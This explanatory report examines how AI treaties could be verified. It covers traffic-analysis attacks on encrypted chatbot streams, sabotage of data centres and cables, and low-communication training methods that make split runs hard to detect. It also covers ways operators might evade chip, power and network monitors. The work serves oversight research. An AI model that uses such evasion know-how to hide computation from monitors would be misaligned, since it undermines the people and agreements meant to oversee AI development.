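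The amount of damage is much less certain. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, but UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) says the number of broken servers was unknown. Measurements of internet traffic can also mislead. TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026) reported that traffic from Yandex had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak and that Russian bot traffic had almost disappeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*, data from the network company Cloudflare later showed that the bots had moved to other hosts. A fall in traffic shows that a service has stopped or moved, but the chips behind it may be intact.

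### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could restrain AI development. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building AI far more capable than humans, they argue, its rivals would fear that the state would dominate them or that nobody could control the AI. The rivals would therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeded, by corrupting training runs, attacking power supplies or, as a last resort, bombing data centres, and a state that expected this would hold back.

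The argument requires rivals to notice a dangerous project in time, and critics doubt that they could. Satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing, and a state might make rapid progress through better methods, without any new buildings. So rivals could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Supporters can reply that a moderate chance of discovery may be enough to deter a government from racing ahead, and that it has to worry about spies, talkative employees and intercepted messages as well as satellites. This is plausible for a project with thousands of staff, but less convincing if the government believes it needs only a few months' lead, because its rivals would have to discover the project, understand it and act within that time.

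Covert sabotage can serve as a warning only if the victim recognises it. Even without an attack, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs may silently produce wrong results every week or two. Its owner could therefore dismiss sabotage as an ordinary fault and carry on, or retaliate for an attack that never happened. If fast16 worked as designed, it may have slowed its target's research, but it could not have deterred anyone who blamed the errors on their own calculations.

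A state can avoid this ambiguity by attacking openly or by privately telling the victim what it has done. Both options remove the deniability that makes covert sabotage attractive, and an open attack risks war. The strikes of 2026 show that states are willing to hit data centres and, in Iran's case, to admit it. But they took place during existing wars, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do in peacetime to stop a rival's training run.

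Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend agreeing in advance on how a confrontation might escalate, building data centres far from cities, and using inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary ones. Inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely, but they would also help a potential attacker work out where to strike, so a state that feared sabotage would have a reason to refuse them.

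## Links between sites: traffic patterns, cuts and taps

An owner can guard a data centre, but its cables run for hundreds or thousands of kilometres through land, exchanges and seas that other people control. An internet provider or a government along the route can record the traffic. This doesn't require the operator's permission, as a tap under an agreement would, but the observer gets no decryption keys and has to work from patterns in the encrypted traffic. Anyone who can reach the cable can also tap or cut it.

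### What encryption leaves visible

The usual internet encryption, called TLS, hides the content of a message. An observer can still see which addresses are communicating, and the direction, time and size of each packet. The size is informative because

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a small constant

Chatbots often send an answer one token at a time, so the packet sizes reveal the length of each token. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding AI agents that employees run without permission.

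An eavesdropper may only want to know who is discussing a certain subject. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the subject of conversations with 28 commercial models. They asked each model about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. Classifiers then had to pick out the money-laundering conversations, including those with wordings they had not seen before. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

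The researchers also estimated that, if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for the same 17 models.

That estimate rests on a small test set, which the published figures suggest had about 2,340 unrelated questions. Finding no false alarms among them is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.13%. At that rate, 10,000 innocent conversations would produce 13 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of the eavesdropper's alerts would be correct. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a company blog post about the research, also warns that the precision figures are projections.

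McDonald and Bar Or alerted the providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences, while some other providers had declined or not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer to disguise the length of the token.

| Defence | Model tested | Classifier's score before | Score after |
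|---|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each piece | GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens sent together | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets mixed in | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Microsoft no longer considers the attack on Azure practical, even though these improvements look small. The projections are consistent with this, since four unprotected models scored between 90 and 94%, and for each of them at most 2.3% of alerts would be correct if the eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations. Dummy packets add the most overhead of the three defences, since they double or triple the traffic.

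### Identifying the model behind the traffic

A verifier probably cares more about which model a site is running than about what its users are asking. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time, and about 92% of the time with 20 models. It could also distinguish between two models that had the same base but different further training.

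Bursts are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Their features alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, compared with 30.2% for total volume and direction. The volume of data a site sends therefore reveals much less than its burst patterns.

The researchers also recorded the traffic of groups of AI agents working together on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts. They identified the task with about 85% accuracy from the group's traffic and 66 to 78% from a single agent's. Accuracy fell to 52% when they trained the classifier on agents that communicated freely and tested it on agents that reported to a central planner, or the other way round.

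A verifier could in principle use this to check whether a site serves the model it has declared, but the experiment was much easier than such a check would be. The observer had examples from every candidate model and recorded each conversation separately, close to the user's machine, whereas a cable leaving a large data centre carries many thousands of conversations at once. An undeclared model would also be missing from the examples, so the classifier would label it as another model. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that such methods need a recording point on the route and a separately trained classifier for each provider, and still produce only a probability.

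### Why training is quiet from outside

Traffic analysis reveals little about a training run that stays in one building. The accelerators exchange gradients at every step over the back-end network, which an outside observer can't see. The main data that has to enter the building is the training text. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At about four bytes per token, that is 59 terabytes. An operator could download it over two months at an average of 90 Mbit/s, or bring it in on disks.

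A site that serves users has far more external traffic than one that only trains a model. Cankaya estimates, for front-end taps, that 200,000 GPUs answering questions would send out about 600 Gbit/s. A large site that uses a lot of power but exchanges little data with the outside world might therefore be training a model, but it might also be running a climate simulation or processing a large file of questions with no users waiting. A site that trains on some chips and serves users with the rest would not show this low traffic.

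### Spreading a run over several sites

If an operator splits a training run between sites, the exchange of gradients becomes visible outside them. A company might do this because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates this with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. A cheating government might split a run because small sites are harder to find.

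Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each site sends an update of two bytes per weight:

10^12 weights × 2 bytes × 8 bits = 1.6 × 10^13 bits per exchange

If the sites exchange updates every 10 seconds, each must send 1.6 Tbit/s, enough to fill four optical channels of 400 Gbit/s. If they exchange updates every 5,000 seconds, the average rate falls to 3.2 Gbit/s, which fits on a single 10 Gbit/s business connection.

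Waiting that long is possible because of a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own share of the data for a set number of steps.
2. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved.
3. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared weights, and start again.

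In symbols, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

where M is the number of sites, θ is the shared weights at the start of the round and θₘ is the weights at site m at the end of it. The method does not give exactly the same result as ordinary training, because each site spends most of the round working from weights that the others have not corrected. Its inventors still found only a small loss of quality with 500 steps between exchanges, according to Epoch AI. If each step takes 10 seconds, that is one exchange every 5,000 seconds.

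Operators can also compress the updates. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested this on a model with two billion weights. Using 4 bits for each value instead of 16 increased the model's error by only 0.09%, but using 2 bits increased it by 32%.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) went further by sending only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Uncompressed 32-bit values would need 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Each participant keeps a record of the changes it did not send and adds them to later updates, so most of the information is eventually sent.

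The table shows these methods applied to the model with a trillion weights. The last row holds only if a compression method tested on a model with 72 billion weights also works on this larger one.

| Update sent by each site | Time between exchanges | Size of update | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight | 10 seconds | 2 terabytes | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| Two bytes per weight | 5,000 seconds | 2 terabytes | 3.2 Gbit/s |
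| 4 bits per weight | 5,000 seconds | 500 gigabytes | 0.8 Gbit/s |
| Largest 64 changes in each 4,096 | 5,000 seconds | 27 gigabytes | 44 Mbit/s |

The exact traffic depends on how the sites are connected. If eight sites pass full updates around a ring, each sends 1.75 times the amount in the table. In the Covenant system, each participant uploads one compressed update but downloads one from every other participant whose work counts in that round.

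### How large these runs have become

Lidin and colleagues' Covenant-72B is the largest public example of a model trained over the internet that has a detailed technical report. It has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join the run over an ordinary internet connection. The participants' chips spent about 94.5% of the time computing. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on most of the other tests. The two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

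Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Covenant-72B needed

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It is almost half the limit in the strictest draft agreement and nearly 50 times the level at which that draft requires monitoring.

0G Labs (2026) disputes the record. The company says it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections, using technology it developed with China Mobile. Its announcement doesn't say how many tokens it used, so the model may have been larger than the record holder's but the training run smaller. In March 2026 the company began training the model again and promised to publish the weights this time.

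Google has tested a more advanced version of DiLoCo between its own data centres. It divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at every step, which replaces occasional bursts of traffic with a steady flow. Training also continues without waiting for slow or broken sites. In simulations by Douillard, Rush and colleagues of a model with 5 billion weights at eight sites, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training.

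The researchers then trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary of the work by Douillard (2026), gives the connection speeds as 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. They call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth.

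Splitting a run can also waste computation. Epoch AI cites experiments in which using eight sites instead of one had the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. On that trend, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much computation as one, and 10,000 sites about six times as much. Google's results suggest the penalty is smaller for larger models. A 9-billion-weight model trained in eight separate groups averaged 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for conventional training.

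Epoch AI estimates that training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade.

A government could split a training run across several data centres without relying on volunteers. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 sites have 5,000 H100s each. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. If splitting the run made it 1.8 times less efficient, it would take about 52 days to match a conventional run of that size. Scher and Thiergart therefore conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

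### What an observer could still notice

A conventional training run split between sites would be easy to notice, because it would need terabits of capacity between places with no obvious need for it. A low-communication run would be far less conspicuous. Cankaya estimates that 5,000 GPUs serving users would send out about 15 Gbit/s. In the trillion-weight example, sending updates every 5,000 seconds would add about 20% to that traffic if they were uncompressed and about 5% if they were 4-bit. The most compressed updates would add only 0.3%, too little to distinguish from ordinary hourly variation.

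The direction of the traffic might be more revealing than the volume. A chatbot site receives short questions and sends longer answers. With the Covenant method, each of the 20 sites would receive updates from the 19 others, at about 0.8 Gbit/s in total. The same few sites might also exchange equal amounts of data day and night for weeks. However, companies copy files between data centres for many ordinary reasons, and nobody tested the classifiers described above on this kind of traffic. An operator could also route the updates through a central server or a commercial storage service, as the Covenant participants did, so that the sites never contact each other directly.

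Some private links reveal even less, because equipment that encrypts a whole optical channel usually transmits at a constant rate, whether or not there is data to send. An observer could then see that two buildings are connected, but not how much data they exchange.

Reinforcement learning needs even less coordination. Many machines generate attempts at a task while a smaller group updates the model, and the attempts can come from a version of the model that is a few steps old. More than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, a run that Epoch AI describes. Most sites in such a run would do inference and send out text, so they would look like ordinary inference sites except that they would regularly download new weights.

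Compression also weakens the proposed bandwidth caps on groups of chips. At 1 Gbit/s, compression would cut the time to send an update of a trillion weights from about four and a half hours to under four minutes. A verifier could lower the cap, but a lower cap would soon interfere with serving users.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that low-bandwidth training makes any given limit harder to enforce, which strengthens the case for tracking chips.

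### Finding a break in a fibre

An attacker may prefer to interrupt the link between two sites. A conventional training run would stop once the sites could no longer exchange gradients, but Google's newer method would continue at the remaining sites and let the disconnected site rejoin later. Low-communication training therefore makes a split run harder to sabotage as well as to detect.

Engineers locate a break with an optical time-domain reflectometer, which sends a short pulse of light into the fibre. A little of the light scatters back from every point along the fibre, and a break usually produces a stronger reflection, after which no more light returns. The delay gives the distance, as in location checks on chips, but finding a break requires a more exact figure for the speed of light in the fibre. The glass slows light by a factor of about 1.468, so each millisecond between the pulse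 and its reflection corresponds to about 102 km of fibre. A reflection that arrives after 0.35 milliseconds comes from about 36 km along the fibre.

Pulse length limits the precision. A 10-nanosecond pulse can separate points about a metre apart, while a 10-microsecond pulse reaches further but cannot separate points less than about a kilometre apart. Engineers also have to convert the length of fibre into a place on the map. If a cable contains 2% more fibre than the length of its route, a break measured at 100 km is about 98 km along the route. Good installation records remove most of this error.

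Long undersea cables have an amplifier every 50 to 100 km, and ordinary amplifiers block light travelling backwards. These cables therefore need return paths in the amplifiers and a more sensitive version of the instrument.

### Vibration, polarisation and lost light

A reflectometer that only detects breaks gives no warning before they happen, but distributed acoustic sensing uses the same scattered light to detect movement. Vibration stretches the glass slightly, which changes the light returning from that point, so the instrument can locate digging or dragging along the cable. Typical systems cover around 100 km and locate a disturbance to within about ten metres. A pulse takes a millisecond to travel 100 km and back, so the instrument can take at most about 1,000 readings a second at that range.

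Another method measures polarisation, the direction in which the light waves vibrate. Bending or shaking a fibre changes it, and the receivers on modern cables track these changes to decode the data. In 2021, researchers from the California Institute of Technology and Google reported in *Science* that they had used these measurements to detect earthquakes and ocean swell along a 10,000 km cable between Los Angeles and Chile, without new equipment in the sea. But the receiver measures the combined effect of the whole cable, so a single reading does not show where the disturbance happened.

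Both methods respond to trains, roadworks and waves as well as to intruders, so the owner has to know what movement is normal on each stretch of the route before raising an alarm. An alarm prevents damage only if a patrol or ship arrives in time.

Tapping leaves a different trace, because a passive tap has to take some of the light. The loss in decibels is

loss = −10 × log₁₀(1 − share of light taken)

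Modern fibre loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometre at the wavelength that long links use, which gives a sense of scale.

| Share of light taken | Loss | Length of fibre with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 dB | 0.2 km |
| 5% | 0.22 dB | 1.1 km |
| 10% | 0.46 dB | 2.3 km |
| 50% | 3.0 dB | 15 km |

Measuring only the total light at the far end of a fibre is a poor way to find a careful tap. A sudden loss of half the light would be obvious, but a loss of 1% would not, because a slightly dirty connector can lose several times as much. A reflectometer does better because it shows the loss as a new step at one point along the fibre, and good instruments can resolve steps of a few hundredths of a decibel. A repair or a tight bend also produces a step, so someone has to inspect that point.

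Comparing a fibre's signal loss with an earlier record can reveal a tap only if the owner made that record before the tap was installed. If an attacker tapped the cable during construction, the record would already include the extra loss. A tap inside an exchange or an amplifier might also leave no unexplained loss, because the equipment there already regenerates or boosts the signal. Encryption is a better defence than searching for lost light, because it leaves someone who taps the fibre with only the traffic pattern to study, like any other outside observer.

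### From a broken cable to a ship

Most damage to undersea cables is accidental. The industry counts roughly 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, and fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of them. An investigator who suspects sabotage therefore has to identify the ship and then show that its crew damaged the cable deliberately.

Identifying the ship is usually the easier part of investigating a cable cut. The network records the second the signal disappeared, and the reflectometer locates the break. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio, so investigators can look for one that crossed the cable at that moment. A ship travelling at 10 knots moves about five metres a second, so few vessels are likely to fit both the time and the place. A ship that suddenly slows without an obvious reason may be dragging an anchor. If a crew has switched off its transmitter, investigators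 can look for the ship in satellite radar images.

A seabed survey can then connect the ship to the damage. An underwater vehicle photographs the cable's broken ends and follows any furrow in the mud. Investigators may find a lost anchor or compare the ship's remaining anchor with the marks.

In September 2025, several cables in the Red Sea failed near Jeddah. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud had slower connections on routes through the Middle East while the company rerouted traffic. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, said a commercial ship had probably dragged its anchor across the cables. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships in the region, so an observer relying on motive alone might easily have suspected sabotage.

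A case in the Gulf of Finland failed in court despite much stronger evidence. On 25 December 2024, the tanker *Eagle S* crossed a power cable and several telecommunications cables as they failed. Finnish authorities boarded the ship and found an anchor missing. Investigators followed a drag mark for tens of kilometres along the seabed and recovered the anchor. Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, who denied causing the damage deliberately.

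In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the *Eagle S* case because it had no jurisdiction. The damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters, and the court treated it as a shipping incident. Under the law of the sea, only the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, or the crew's home countries could prosecute. Investigators had connected the ship to the broken cables, but the court never had to decide whether the crew had acted on purpose or for a government.

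## Combining the evidence in an agreement

Each method described leaves a gap that a determined operator could use. Power readings can show that a training run is under way but give little idea of its size, and traffic records don't cover a site that nobody has declared. A treaty would therefore have to combine methods. The benefit of combining them depends on whether the same trick can defeat several at once.

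### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues arrange the main methods in six layers. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that together cover every way of cheating, so a complete layer could verify an agreement without the others.

| Layer | What it contributes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The most detailed record of what each chip ran | The verifier can't trust the chip's supplier, or the owner breaks the protections |
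| Network taps | A comparison of the traffic between chips with the declared work | The fastest links need redesigned equipment, and encrypted traffic needs keys |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running of declared work | An estimate of total chip use that doesn't rely on the chip's own reports | A wide margin of error leaves room for hidden work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of any kind of violation, with little new technology | Only a few loyal people know |
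| Interviews with staff | Slips and contradictions from people who did not mean to report anything | Staff lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no cooperation from the other side | Other states may be unable to check it |

The three human layers could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. Amodo, which is developing pilot systems, also expects technical proofs of narrow claims to be used alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

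Satellite images, cameras, financial audits and 12 other methods count only as supplements, because a careful operator can evade them or because they cover too little. However, evading them can expose an operator to a stronger layer of detection. For example, satellites would miss an undersea data centre, but few companies know how to build one, and their staff could report it.

### What a second and third check add

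Suppose three checks each catch half of all violations. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%. If a shared weakness makes them all miss the same violations, together they catch only 50%, the same as one check alone.

Real checks would probably fall somewhere between. Suppose that one violation in five exploits a shared weakness, such as a corrupt official with access to every instrument, and that the checks fail independently on the rest. To catch half of all violations, each check must catch 62.5% of the other four-fifths. Together they catch

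0.8 × (1 − 0.375³) ≈ 76%

Adding more checks that the official can tamper with would never raise the chance of detecting a violation above 80%. Adding one that the official can't tamper with, and that also catches half of violations, would raise it to 88%. This is why it helps to combine checks that fail for different reasons.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which may be optimistic. A small, loyal team could defeat all three human layers. Taps and sensors both rely on equipment that the operator must not tamper with, and probably on a trusted cluster to analyse the results. To reinforce each other, the checks also have to cover the same violation, since even three excellent checks on declared chips cannot find a hidden site.

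Adding checks also increases the number of false alarms. The table assumes that each of three independent checks catches half of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites a year.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations caught | Honest sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 50% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 87.5% | 14.3% |
| At least two of the three | 50% | 0.7% |

A verifier can apply different rules to different decisions. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, then to more intrusive checks, and finally to a temporary halt of the cluster or partial penalties. A verifier could request clarification after one alarm and carry out an inspection after two.

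### Whistleblowers and interviews

Large AI projects need many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 people it is 18%.

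The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is unrealistic if a government chooses them for loyalty and watches them. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Western governments suspected this but got their first detailed inside account only when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

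Baker and colleagues try to make reporting safer than defection. Ordinary tools for private communication don't help an employee whose government has put a camera in the room or tampered with the computer. Their proposal would therefore require companies to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby office that the verifier controls. If every visit were the same length, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

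An employee might not know that anything was wrong, so the visit could include asking them to check the employer's declarations. The employee would use a supervised computer to read the parts related to their own work, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen. A researcher who knew how many chips a model had used would notice if the company had declared far fewer.

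Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, in awards of 10 to 30% of the fines that their information led to. A treaty could also offer asylum. To discourage invented accusations, rewards could be paid only when other evidence confirms a report.

Interviews might expose people who don't want to report, because a group has to keep its story consistent under questioning. A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more effective, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because governments could abuse it.

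Human sources also protect the technical layers. An operator needs specialists to defeat a chip's security, and one academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers. A verifier could try to give most of them a way to report violations. But as AI systems take over research and engineering, a violation will need fewer accomplices. Companies could train the AI systems to refuse such work and report it, though someone would then only have to remove that training.

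### Inspectors on site

Inspectors disagree more about what access would tell them than about access itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, notes that someone standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspectors should therefore examine the company as well as the machines. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff and read internal messages, code, experiment logs and chip telemetry, and AI agents would search the records for possible violations.

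This would make it very difficult to hide a large forbidden project inside an inspected company. But inspectors would still depend on the company's own records, and a government could move the project to a military laboratory outside the scheme. The AI Frontiers proposal relies on audits of chip production and sales to limit that risk, so chips with no known owner are a problem for it too. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from an advisory board, also says that company self-reporting can't replace outside oversight.

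### What arms control found and missed

Nuclear treaties also combined several sources of evidence. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an earlier review by Baker, the United States and the Soviet Union verified some treaties with satellites and presumably spies. Under others, they also declared the number, type and location of their weapons, and inspectors confirmed these declarations, mostly with simple measurements. Test bans rely on an international network of about 300 stations that detect sound waves and airborne particles.

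These methods revealed some serious violations. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Despite the photographs, the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The inspectors asked to visit two more sites. North Korea refused, and in 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A right to inspect on demand can therefore produce evidence even when the other side refuses, though it doesn't stop the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation after such a refusal.

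Inspectors who kept to declared sites missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. An AI agency would probably need the same help. Its task would also be harder than that of missile inspectors, who could count objects that had only one use, because the same accelerator can serve customers and later train a forbidden model.

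### Assurance against secrecy

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground test from a natural tremor, so the two sides discussed inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, but the United States wanted seven. They never settled this dispute, which was one of several, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

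In an August 2026 article for the military affairs publication War on the Rocks, Daley uses this episode to argue that better technology won't by itself produce an agreement. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying it would risk. Daley expects the same conflict over AI, because one cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who checks a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

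Better monitoring can expose more sensitive information. A list of computing jobs with no details might still reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a record of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and purchase records, such data could expose far more than either side intended. The inspected state also has to consider what a future AI system might infer from data that its rival stores today. If it restricts the data in response, the remaining doubt gives domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more inspections.

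Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to confirm what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. Cankaya's design aims for this by showing the verifier only hashes and the isolated facility's answers, in a format both sides agreed in advance. If the only possible answers are yes and no, 3,200 checks reveal at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, likewise argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

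That is a good answer for models, code and customers' messages if the facility is secure. It is weaker against Daley's concern about patterns of activity, because the number and timing of the hashes could show how busy a cluster is. A fixed schedule with dummy records would hide this. Power readings and lists of chip locations would need separate protection, and a state that feared sabotage might refuse to share the lists. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

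AI Frontiers, by contrast, argues that inspectors might learn few secrets that a rival couldn't already obtain, because employees change jobs, laboratories publish research and hackers steal files. This may be true of many commercial methods, but it is a less persuasive reason to admit foreign inspectors to clusters that run intelligence work.

### The main proposals

MIRI's draft agreement, the strictest of those compared earlier, would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and prohibit dangerous research. Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It*, which covers chip use, provides for continuous checks at declared clusters and lets an international agency choose the methods.

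In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could already verify a joint project to which each contributes resources, but not rules on what data centres compute. They expect that five years of serious effort would make such rules verifiable, though detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very difficult to check. Plan A would put nearly all chips in licensed sites that both governments can audit, according to *Introducing Plan A*.

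| Proposal | What it would monitor | Access it needs | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Chip clusters, the size of training runs and dangerous research | Inspectors, cameras, sensors and re-running at the agency's facility | Could start now and tighten in stages |
| Oxford report | Development and use of AI in data centres | Special hardware in data centres, and a data centre that both sides have verified | A few years, up to five |
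| Plan A | New and existing chips, and the work at licensed sites | Chipmakers' customer records, and auditors at factories and data centres | One to two years for the monitoring technology |
| Whole-lab inspection | Research and training at leading companies | Staff, buildings and nearly all internal records | No new technology |

Much of the difference in preparation time comes from how much each proposal keeps secret from inspectors. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that states will use AI for their most sensitive work and still have to account for it. They also assume that operators can split training between small sites with little loss. The AI Frontiers proposal avoids years of development by letting inspectors see almost everything.

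The proposals also differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. A reader's comment on *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes Plan A's estimate that China, starting a year before the deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, this capacity would perform 10^27 operations in under three weeks, so a secret project could break even the most permissive limit.

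Plan A accepts that risk on the expectation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement therefore has a rough deadline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and *Introducing Plan A* concludes that an AI agreement should achieve its aims within a decade or two. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

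### Pausing before the tools are ready

If Harack and colleagues are right that states can't yet verify rules on computation, a shutdown may be the only pause that rivals could check now. Confirming that a building uses almost no electricity is much easier than identifying what its chips are computing. A site with 10,000 H100s that drew 1% of its normal power could run about 100 chips, which would need more than nine months to reach 10^24 operations. But a shutdown would leave hidden sites unchecked, and it would stop services people use as well as training.

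AI Futures Project suggests a milder stopgap in which American companies would use all their computing power for inference until the government had better measures. A government can enforce this on its own companies by demanding their records. An agreement between rival governments would require a reliable way to tell inference from disguised training, which the sensors tested so far can't guarantee. AI Frontiers argues that there is no need to choose between waiting and shutting down, because human inspectors could enforce detailed limits straight away.

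Sceptics think a state would defeat any near-term verification system. According to AI Frontiers, they argue that a government with physical control of its chips could extract their keys, fake their workloads or use lasers to change individual bits. These attacks are a serious problem for the chip layer, but they would not silence a whistleblower or hide a building's cooling towers. They are therefore a better argument against relying on chips than against verification in general.

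A lack of common interest would be harder to overcome. Daley points out that a state that expects a lasting advantage from its lead would gain little by giving its rival warning, however good the detection instruments were.

Other critics object to the intrusion, including those who called Plan A a "global panopticon". Baker and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, and they would limit it to work that uses thousands of chips for months. MIRI's draft covers clusters as small as 16 H100s, so it would reach many more organisations. Personal devices might stay outside the rules for some time. Astral Codex Ten cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many for a government to recruit in secret.

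### What governments have agreed

The research field is still small. About 40 people attended the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, according to Cankaya's *All Hands on Deck to Build the Datacenter Lie Detector*, and more than 100 came to the *AViD Workshop 2026*. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilot systems, having the best available attackers test them, and only then manufacturing equipment in quantity.

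Political interest grew in the summer of 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. IFP wants the US government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

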